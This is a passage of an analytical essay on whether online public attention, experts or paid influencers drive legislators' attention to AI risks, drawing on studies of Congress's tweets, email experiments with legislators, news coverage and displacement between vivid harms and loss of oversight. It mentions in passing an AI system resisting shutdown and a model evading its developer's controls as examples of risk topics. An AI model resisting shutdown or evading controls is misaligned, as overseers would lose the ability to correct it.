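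He repeated the same-week analysis member by member and again found that Congress posted more when the public posted more. He estimated the increase at 1.10 tweets a week for all members together, but at 5.45 for the 42 who tweeted most about AI. Both estimates can be right only if the other members posted less when the public posted more, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

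People who put #AI in their tweets differ from the general public, which had only weak influence in the study by Barberá and colleagues. Schiff describes them as people with a heightened interest in the subject, which makes them more like the attentive public, whom members of Congress did follow to some extent. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Together, they suggest that people who already care about an issue tend to post about it slightly before legislators do, and that this explains a small part of what legislators post.

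### Economic and ethical concerns

Schiff also asked whether the way people talked about AI mattered. He used lists of keywords to identify three issue frames, or ways of presenting an issue that stress one side of it. The innovation frame covers economic growth and business, the ethics frame covers social and ethical harms, and the competition frame covers rivalry with China and military uses. A tweet could belong to several frames or to none.

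| Frame | Additional congressional tweets a week | Base | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Only the innovation frame shows a statistically significant relationship at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). Schiff concludes that members of Congress may listen to the public only when it talks about AI's economic side. If so, online concern about AI's dangers is less likely to reach them.

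The ethics result is weak evidence for such a conclusion. Congress posted only about two tweets a week in this frame, and the estimated effect is a quarter of a tweet, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range from a decrease of about 5% to an increase of about 31%. That range includes the 20.2% for innovation, so the two frames may not differ.

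The choice of hashtag is another reason for caution, because many people who use #AI are enthusiasts or work in technology. Only about 5% of their tweets used an ethics keyword, compared with 19% for innovation. A mother worried about her son's chatbot would probably not add #AI to her post. Schiff acknowledges that the people most concerned with AI ethics, such as academics and civil society groups, probably differ from the users he sampled.

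The keyword lists were also worse at detecting tweets about ethics than tweets about innovation. In a hand check of 1,000 public tweets, the ethics list matched 70% of the relevant ones and the innovation list matched 95%. Such errors tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

The growth of the ethics frame deserves more attention than the p-values. Between 2017 and 2019, it grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half. Among the public, it grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%. In the New York Times, where articles are long enough to include several frames, it rose from about 70% to more than 90%.

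Users of #AI changed too little to have plausibly caused such a large change among members. Members must have learned about AI's ethical problems mainly from other sources, such as the press, advocacy groups, researchers or their colleagues. This fits the insider view better than the online-attention view, although it doesn't show which of these sources mattered. Users who tweeted without the hashtag may also have played a part.

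The statistical tests provide almost no evidence about this change. Before running them, Schiff removed long-term trends from the data, which is standard practice because two unrelated things that both grow over time will otherwise seem connected. The tests therefore show only whether unusually busy weeks for the public coincide with unusually busy weeks for Congress or come shortly before them. If years of posts gradually persuaded members that AI was an ethical problem, the tests would not detect it.

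### From Twitter in 2019 to X in 2026

Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release. At that point, most Americans had never used a chatbot, and nobody had yet sued over a suicide linked to one. Today AI affects voters directly, and members who post about it are addressing more than a small group of enthusiasts. That could make members more responsive to the public, or they could rely on the public less for information about AI, since they now hear about it every day from lobbyists, donors and the news.

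The study also had no separate frame for loss of oversight. Its list of ethics terms included the phrase "human control" and any word beginning with "safe", along with words for bias, privacy, unemployment and the environment. A tweet about an AI system that resists being shut down would have been in the same category as one about the safety of self-driving cars. Schiff notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame became more prominent in the 2020s. His results can't show whether Congress follows public concern about loss of oversight specifically.

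The platform has changed too. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Some users left for competitors such as Bluesky and Threads, and in 2023 the company ended the free access to data that researchers had relied on. Even *All the Tweets Fit to Print*, published in August 2026, uses tweets only up to July 2023. Its main finding concerns influence in the other direction. Members who tweet more in a given week also get more news coverage that week, though here again a newsworthy event could cause both.

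Politicians can also respond to attention without joining the discussion. *Distracting from the Epstein files?* (2025) examines President Trump's posts on Truth Social and finds that their novelty shifted in the days after media attention to the Epstein files increased, which is consistent with an attempt to change the subject. The evidence is observational, and one president is hardly typical. But a lead-lag test that counts only posts about the original subject would miss this kind of response. A legislator embarrassed by an AI scandal, perhaps because a company involved is a donor, might also try to change the subject.

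All of these studies measure what legislators post, which is part of the symbolic agenda. Gilardi and colleagues themselves call the Twitter agenda symbolic, and they expected it to respond to the media more easily than actual decisions would.

### Bills and hearings instead of posts

Some evidence suggests that legislators' posts reflect their legislative work. In the Congress of 2015 and 2016, senators' priorities on Twitter broadly matched the subjects of the bills they sponsored. But a senator who has worked on an issue for years will both tweet about it and sponsor bills on it, so this match doesn't show that posts by the public lead to bills.

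Police reform shows how hard it is to tell whether online attention causes legislation. In the period before Representative Karen Bass introduced the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act in June 2020, nearly 68,000 tweets were part of the Twitter conversation directed at her, and many urged her to act. That timing fits the view that legislators follow online attention. But a police officer had murdered Floyd two weeks before the bill, and protests had spread across the country. Bass also chaired the Congressional Black Caucus, which had its own reasons to act. With only one bill and nothing to compare it with, nobody can separate the effect of the tweets from the effect of the killing.

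Introducing a bill does not always mean that a legislator is seriously trying to pass it. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) reports that bills with many cosponsors tend to appear early in a two-year Congress. The bills with fewer cosponsors that follow could be message bills, which are meant to signal a position rather than become law, but the paper did not examine the bills' content or the members' intentions. If online attention produced more message bills, the number of bills introduced would rise without changing what Congress seriously considers. To detect an effect on the substantive agenda, a study would need to record which bills got a markup or a vote.

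An increase in hearings after a viral post is hard to interpret, because it could mean that members wanted to be seen responding or that they wanted to learn enough to write a bill. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) compared congressional hearings on abortion with hearings on genetically modified organisms. Democratic members did the most arguing at the abortion hearings, while witnesses did the most at the hearings on genetically modified organisms, which suggests that members had come to those for information. Hearings on loss of oversight are probably more like the ones on genetically modified organisms.

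No lead-lag study appears to use AI bills, hearings or laws as the outcome, partly because the method needs many observations at regular intervals. Congress passes far too few laws on any one AI risk to analyze them week by week. States introduce enough bills, but many legislatures meet for only part of the year and set deadlines for introducing bills, so bills arrive in bunches regardless of what people are discussing online.

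Drafting also takes months, as it did for SB 1047. A model with seven daily lags could not link that bill's introduction in February 2024 to anything in 2023, even if the publicity around ChatGPT had given Scott Wiener the idea. Lags of six months or a year would be more realistic, but so much else happens in that time that a statistical link would be weak evidence of influence.

Researchers could make some progress by separating attention to a risk from attention to a remedy. *Social Media and Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Switzerland* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) counted tweets about the disease separately from tweets about face masks and contact-tracing apps. It also included tweets by the public, which the group's earlier study had lacked. For AI, researchers could count posts about chatbots harming children separately from posts about age limits or a particular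 bill. If legislators proposed a specific remedy after the public demanded it, that would be stronger evidence of influence than both groups starting to discuss the same harm.

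## Whose attention counts?

A lead-lag test can show that people posted about an AI risk before legislators did, but not why legislators listened. It counts a post by a famous scientist and a post by a teenager as one post each. The number of people posting should matter most if online attention leads, while who they are should matter more if insiders decide. The finding that members of Congress follow their own supporters more than the general public suggests that who posts matters too.

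### Votes and credibility

If thousands of people in a district post angrily about a chatbot, some of them may vote against a representative who ignores them. A large number of posts is therefore evidence of how people may vote, but only if the people posting live in the legislator's district and care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

A legislator listens to a respected scientist to find out whether a risk is real and whether a proposed law would reduce it, not to win the scientist's one vote, which is usually in another district. An expert's support also makes a bill easier to defend.

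The information a legislator needs depends on the risk. The harm from sexual deepfakes is obvious, so the legislator mainly needs to learn how much voters care. With loss of oversight, the legislator must first decide whether to believe the warning, and ten thousand reposts by non-specialists help little more with that than one does. The theory therefore predicts that mass amplification matters more for shareable harms and elite amplification matters more for technical ones, but no experiment has tested this.

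The standing of the people who give a warning and the public attention it gets are hard to study separately because each can produce the other. If an AI researcher resigns in public and the post spreads to millions of people, legislators learn that an expert is worried and that many voters have noticed. But a warning from eminent people does not always move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction as the most successful of these warnings at getting public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Senators still invited several of the people behind the warnings to testify that year. This is some of the best evidence that standing can bring a risk to legislators' attention without much public demand, although ChatGPT's popularity had also made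 senators curious about AI.

Attention that starts with ordinary users often reaches legislators through journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* notes that decades of research show reporters regularly turn to official and elite sources, including on science and technology. A newspaper article about a parent's viral post may well include a professor's opinion.

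### An email to almost every state legislator

The most direct experiment on what interests legislators in AI took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States. They published the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023).

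The researchers wrote six versions of the email by combining three kinds of content with two issue frames, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. They assigned the versions at random.

| Content of the email | What the office received | Engagement compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the US and China | 34% higher |
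| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets | 28% higher |
| Background (the control) | A description of the think tank and a link to its website | – |

Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked a link to further material and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

The percentages are relative increases, so they can describe small numbers of offices. In an invented example where 5% of the control offices engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to 6.7%, and a 28% increase to 6.4%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, stories would have engaged about seven more offices than expert information, so it is sensible to treat the two as roughly equal, as the researchers do.

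Experts' facts did not do better than stories, even though the subject is so technical. Schiff and Schiff (2024) say in an article about the experiment for a London School of Economics blog that the result surprised them. It gives the online-attention view some support, because ordinary users also pass on stories about one victim, and legislators' offices evidently respond to such stories too.

The experiment varied what the emails said, but they all came from the same credible think tank. It can't show whether an office would have responded to the story of Robert Williams if thousands of strangers had posted it. The results apply most directly to insiders, who can get a legislator's attention with a good story as easily as with a fact sheet.

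In the email experiment, the two frames did equally well among legislators of each party. This casts doubt on the suggestion in Schiff's Twitter study that policymakers listen mainly when people discuss AI's economic side. Both results could be right, since the Twitter data covered Congress and the emails went to the states, but random assignment makes the email result more trustworthy. The email result also shows that a story can work without a victim, since rivalry with China is a very diffuse subject. Advocates worried about loss of oversight could presumably tell stories too, but the experiment did not test one on that subject.

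Offices engaged more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had less experience with AI policy. The second finding suggests that the same email would have a smaller effect now that most legislatures have debated AI bills.

### From a click to a position

Clicking on a link takes a few seconds, and a legislator's assistant may do it. Attending a webinar takes longer but doesn't commit a legislator to anything. An opponent of regulation might attend to find out what its supporters are planning. The experiment therefore measured a step before even the symbolic agenda, since a legislator who reads about AI has not yet said anything in public.

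Experiments on other subjects show why the distinction matters. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports on five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about addiction. The emails went to federal and state lawmakers who had already taken an interest in the subject, and included no personal story, the sender's own story or someone else's. The title gives the main result, which was again measured by opens, clicks and replies.

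A message can also interest one party and not the other. For *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022), researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma and gave some of them figures on what it cost their own state. The figures made Democrats more likely to open the emails but had no such effect on Republicans.

Stories can even reduce support for a policy, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found when they tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators. Something similar could happen with AI. A legislator who reads about a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot might blame the company or might wonder why the parents didn't notice, and a click on the story wouldn't show which.

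*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) provides better evidence that information affects legislators' decisions. Adam Zelizer spent two years working for a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each one on a random selection of the bills. The briefings affected the legislators' positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he explains that their colleagues then took cues from the best-informed members.

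An expert who persuades one legislator may therefore influence several more. This fits the history of SB 1047, which began with a few conversations between Scott Wiener and people who knew the technology. But Zelizer worked inside the building for a group the legislators belonged to or dealt with, so he had far better access than most experts do. He also briefed them on bills that already existed, so his experiment is more about how legislators choose sides than about which problems they take up.

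### Whether experts can move the public

Experts who can't reach legislators can try to persuade voters instead. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed how American media covered AI and what prominent people told the public about it, then ran an experiment in a representative national survey. The messages were about racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of large language models. They randomly varied the content and source of each message and measured support for regulating AI. The email experiment on legislators did not vary the source.

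Raviv's wider research suggests that the source matters. According to a profile by the Columbia Data Science Institute, people's views on AI can shift "significantly" when a trusted, nonpartisan source explains the technology's ethical, economic or political implications. The profile draws on several of her projects, so the finding can't be attributed to the survey experiment alone, and "significantly" is not a measure of how large the shift was.

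In another of these projects, Margalit and Raviv randomly gave more than 1,500 workers either a human or an AI "boss" that assigned their tasks. Having an AI boss changed how well people worked but not what they thought about using AI in government decisions. Reading information about the technology did change their views, even when the information conflicted with their own experience. If that holds more widely, using AI every day may do less to make people want regulation than hearing about AI from someone they trust. However, taking orders from software for a few tasks is a much milder experience than finding a fake nude of oneself online, so the finding may not extend to people with experiences like that.

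Other evidence points to smaller effects. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), news about technology's impact on jobs changed people's views on regulation only modestly on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the message about AI. Experts may therefore find it easiest to persuade people who already follow the subject. That could still help them, because members of Congress pay more attention to people who follow politics closely than to the public at large.

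### A protest movement on Twitter

The clearest comparison of different kinds of online attention comes from outside AI. *Quantifying power and consequences of social media protest* (Freelon, McIlwain and Clark, 2018) uses almost ten months of Twitter posts about police brutality to examine whose activity came before attention from political elites. It compares Black Lives Matter, conservatives who opposed the movement, and mainstream news outlets.

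Researchers separately measured three sources of power: numbers (how many people took part), unity (roughly how far they kept to a common message) and commitment (how persistently the same people took part). A post that goes viral for a day scores high on numbers and low on commitment.

Black Lives Matter's activity predicted news coverage of police brutality, and that coverage was the strongest predictor of attention from political elites. The movement thus seems to have reached politicians mainly through journalists. For all the groups, commitment was the best of the three measures at predicting the response of elites.

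The result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the online-attention view, under which a million people who share a post once should have more influence than a thousand who keep returning to the subject. The campaign for the Take It Down Act looks more like the second case. Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani and their families kept telling their stories for well over a year, long after the Taylor Swift images had left most people's feeds.

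As in any lead-lag study, outside events could explain the pattern. In this case, the movement, the press and politicians could have been responding to the same police killings at different speeds. Commitment on Twitter may also be a proxy for activism elsewhere, because many of the people who kept posting were presumably also marching or contacting officials. The study measured politicians' attention to police brutality, not the laws they passed.

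### Paid influencers

All of this assumes that people who post about AI do so because they care. Some of them do it for money.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI over more than a year. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI campaigns that seemed to come from Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Most of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", defended chip sales to China or opposed regulation in other ways. Only three urged caution about AI.

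Dowdell traced the campaigns through their links. Each click went almost instantly through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign, and some of the final web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. An old version of Urban Legend's software contained terms under which the firm paid influencers for clicks and similar actions. The firm declined to comment.

The evidence that one firm coordinated the posts is strong, but the evidence about who paid the firm is much weaker. One post identified itself as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to the same donors as the super PAC Leading the Future. Hardly any of the others disclosed a sponsor. Some campaigns helped Nvidia, but that does not prove Nvidia paid for them. Build American AI has also paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to International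 Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relied on reporting by WIRED.

Groups that want stricter rules also pay for attention, though often more openly. The nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The group also sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow, which got 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on an advertising campaign for AI regulation, according to Combs's *'Protect what's human'* (2026). Its *Digital Media Accelerator* supports creators who cover AI risks. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three programmes to mobilise creators and musicians in October.

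Some offers on this side also come from undisclosed funders. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered to pay her to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said that the firm supplied the script but would not name its client, and that she refused. The Chinese site Huxiu relayed her story, which nobody seems to have confirmed independently.

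Some political influencers seem willing to hide that they are paid for their posts. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers. It offered them up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate if they hid the payment. Twenty-one were interested and did not object to hiding it, and five declined, according to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). Some of the 21 might have backed out before posting anything.

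American law does little to prevent this. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) explain in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that federal guidance on disclosing sponsors covers influencers who promote toothpaste but not those who promote a political cause. The disclaimers that election law requires on advertisements usually don't apply to influencers' posts either. Firms can hire a group of influencers to make a subject seem popular, a practice that closely resembles the coordinated fake activity that platforms ban. The paper also mentions automated accounts in India that posted interviews with Michigan voters for a fee.

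### What paid posts do to the numbers

Paid posts are probably a small share of what people write about AI. Dowdell found about 8,000 posts with Urban Legend's tracking links, most of them unrelated to AI, while Schiff counted millions of public tweets about AI even before chatbots became popular. But on a narrow subject such as chip exports, 80 influencers with large followings could produce much of what a congressional aide sees in a week.

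Paid promotion also distorts the evidence on timing. If a trade group pays influencers to promote an idea a month before it pushes for a bill, legislators will appear to be following the public, and insiders' influence will look like evidence that online attention decides what reaches legislators.

Still, some of the people who watched ControlAI's sponsored videos no doubt started to worry about AI, and their worry is as real as anyone else's. View counts can't show how many did, because they measure how many people saw a message, which depends partly on the sponsor's budget.

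Fake accounts seem less effective at changing minds than their reputation suggests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) draws its conclusion from a field experiment. But someone who floods a legislator's office with messages only needs to convince the staff that voters already care, not persuade the voters themselves.

Staff would have trouble spotting the deception from the text alone. Legislators largely can't tell machine-written messages from human-written ones, according to research by Kreps and Kriner cited in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025). Even before chatbots, congressional staff often could not tell whether a post came from a constituent.

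Officials can respond by ignoring volume. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The fakes came from both sides, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The commission's chair had said the number of comments mattered less than their substance, and the commission repealed the rules. Its members aren't elected, so they could ignore the numbers more safely than legislators could.

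Congressional staff already seem to discount messages that take little effort. In the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys, staff said form letters and social media comments would sway a member far less than visits from constituents. Nobody has tested whether staff also discount a surge of posts about AI. If they do, easily produced fake messages will make them rely more on people they know, including lobbyists and established advocacy groups. A fake campaign could therefore strengthen these insiders even when their opponents run it.

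### Insiders against crowds

The evidence that insiders' attention counts is strongest for what a law should contain. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) combined policy documents, social media data and the legislator experiment, and concluded that the early American agenda on AI was "primarily expert-driven". The public did not seem to play a key role in drawing attention to AI's ethical problems or in shaping specific policies. His research covered the years before ChatGPT, when few voters had a reason to think about AI.

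Later evidence from official consultations is similar. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson compared how the United States, Australia and Colombia asked for public comments on AI policy. According to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and policymakers rarely showed whether the comments had affected their decisions. Officials might have used some comments without saying so. The study is also weak evidence about crowds on social media, because far fewer people write to a consultation than share a video.

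The evidence that crowds influence politicians mostly concerns what politicians pay attention to, and it suggests that people who are persistent or politically committed have more effect than people who share a post once. Online crowds can make a risk hard to ignore, especially when journalists take it up, but experts and organised groups have more influence over the remedy.

No published study seems to have separately varied how many people draw attention to an AI risk and what standing those people have, then observed what legislators did. Schiff and Schiff kept the sender the same, Mitts and Raviv studied the public rather than legislators, and Freelon and his co-authors had no control over who posted.

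An advocacy group with members across a state could run such an experiment. It would randomly assign districts to have either five or five hundred members write to their legislator. It would also have a well-known AI researcher call half the offices in each set, then record which legislators sponsored a bill on the subject. The messages would have to come from real constituents, because inventing them would deceive the offices and add to fake public pressure. A single state has few legislators, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

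## Do shareable harms displace loss of oversight?

If persistent posting can make a risk hard for legislators to ignore, they may neglect risks that fewer people post about. Parents share the story of a teenager who died after months of talking to a chatbot, but few people share an explanation of how a model might evade its developer's controls. The displacement claim is that every hearing on chatbots takes the place of one on loss of oversight.

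Many critics of AI companies claim the reverse, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Britain's House of Lords has taken a similar view, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

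*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that effect draws attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for the talk of extinction too. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, since companies worry a great deal about harms that could damage their brands.

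To establish that shareable harms displace loss of oversight, researchers would have to show that legislators paid less attention to loss of oversight than they otherwise would have, and that they did so because they were interested in a more vivid harm.

### Attention as a fixed total

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, social problems compete for places in public arenas such as the press and the legislature, and each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". For a congressional committee, the limit is the number of hearings it can hold, as *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* notes. A problem also needs sustained drama to keep its place, which favours shareable harms.

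Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned this idea into an equation. With one competing issue, it is:

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

*P* is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and *Q* is the share that names the rival issue. *M* and *N* are the numbers of news stories about the issue and its rival. All four values are from the previous week, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly people respond to the coverage. The first part of the equation represents the people the issue wins from its rival, and the second part represents the people it loses.

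An issue that few people care about has few people to lose to a rival issue. Suppose that 2% of the public names loss of oversight as its main AI concern, 10% names chatbot harm, and people respond equally to coverage of either. Stories about chatbots could then draw at most 2% of the public away from loss of oversight, while stories about loss of oversight could draw up to five times as many people away from chatbot harm. On this model, a neglected risk is hurt more by a lack of coverage than by coverage of its rival.

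Zhu tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. The deficit and the war took attention from each other. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Of the six relationships tested, two were significant in the predicted direction, two were in that direction but not significant, and two went the other way. Zhu's count of four results in the theory's favour is generous, because it includes the two that were not significant.

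Zhu also had only 16 polls and interpolated the weeks between them. The three issues made up about 40% of the public's answers, so an issue could grow at the expense of something Zhu did not measure.

*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) supports the general idea over a much longer period. It analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, with no change in the balance over time. Part of this competition comes from the question's format, because a person who can name only one problem has to drop an old answer to give a new one. But even when people can name as many as they like, they give no more than four or five on average, according to studies that Zhu cites.

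These studies are about competition between broad subjects such as war and the economy. A person who answers "AI" in a poll might be thinking of chatbots, jobs or extinction, so attention to different AI risks could rise together even if AI as a whole competes with inflation for attention.

### Ten hearings, then thirty

The total is not always fixed, either. Suppose that a legislature holds ten hearings on AI one year and thirty the next.

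| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, deepfakes and other shareable harms | 4 | 20 |
| Loss of oversight | 2 | 3 |
| Other AI subjects | 4 | 7 |
| All AI hearings | 10 | 30 |
| Loss of oversight as a share of the total | 20% | 10% |

The share of hearings devoted to loss of oversight fell by half, although the number rose by one. Advocates can argue that the risk is getting less attention relative to others, and legislators can reply that they held more hearings on it than before.

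Neither number shows whether displacement occurred, because that depends on how many hearings loss of oversight would have had without the uproar over chatbots. If the legislature would have stayed at ten hearings, two would have been on loss of oversight, so the uproar raised the count by one, to three. If the legislature would have expanded to thirty anyway and kept the old proportions, six would have been on loss of oversight, so the uproar lowered the count by three.

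Imbalance, where a risk gets less attention than its seriousness warrants, can exist without displacement. Legislators might neglect loss of oversight because it is hard to understand, because it has few victims, or because efforts to address it face organised opposition. In that case, holding fewer hearings on chatbots would not lead to more on loss of oversight.

Congress can hold more AI hearings, as the jump in witnesses in 2023 showed. Floor time is much harder to expand, so displacement, if it happens, is more likely among bills waiting for a vote than among subjects for hearings.

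### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The best experimental evidence is about the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the online platform Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

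The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years and how significant they would be.

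Headlines warning of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the same headlines' effects on ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
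|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If warnings of extinction distracted people, these changes would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, but only one of the six is statistically significant. The one negative result narrowly missed significance in May and did not recur in June. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

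This is good evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument. But participants could raise every rating at once, whereas people setting an agenda have to put one issue ahead of another. Someone who rates both bias and extinction at eight out of ten still has to choose which to call a senator about. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, but the article's results concern the ratings. The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, which may differ from that of months of coverage.

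Hoes and Gilardi report results in only one direction. They do not report whether the group that read about present harms became less worried about extinction, which would bear more directly on the claim that shareable harms displace loss of oversight.

The result also may not hold for legislators, who, unlike survey participants, have to take time from one subject to give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the same experiments and says that people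 should generally assume claims of distraction are false, but the experiments can't support that assumption for legislatures.

### Which AI risks the news covers

If shareable harms are crowding out technical risks, this may well start in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

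| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| System safety and failures | 20.0% | under 20% | under 20% | under 20% | 21.4% | under 20% |
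| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

Privacy and security got less coverage than any of these. Human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, got the least, at about 9% of articles. A chatbot's harm to a child would often fall in this category. The data end in the month when the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's death began, so companion chatbots were probably not yet drawing much coverage away from other risks.

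The system safety category is much wider than loss of oversight, because it also covers AI that doesn't work well. In US coverage of system safety, left-leaning outlets tended to describe weak safeguards and unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, extinction and loss of control.

The political differences in other categories were easier to measure. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%, partly because right-leaning outlets wrote about AI systems they considered biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms more often (36.7% against 25.7%), and both sides covered misinformation in about a fifth of their articles. Legislators who follow partisan news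 may therefore understand "AI risk" differently from colleagues in the other party.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same three researchers classified 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period and gave existential risk its own category. About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Cognitive risks, which include overreliance and harm to mental health, appeared in 14.2%. Content safety appeared in 8.3%, existential risk in 7.2% and environmental risk in 1.9%. Existential risk appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

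Content safety includes child sexual abuse material and the fake nudes of Taylor Swift, which are among the most shareable AI harms. Existential risk got almost as much coverage, so vividness alone does not explain what journalists choose to cover. The gap between the two is too small to interpret because the language model was less accurate on this task. The researchers found that it had put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories.

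Both samples include only free articles, which excludes much of what newspapers with paywalls publish. Neither study reports how each risk's share of coverage changed from month to month, so both describe an imbalance in coverage but can't show whether one risk displaced another.

### Chatbot harm to children

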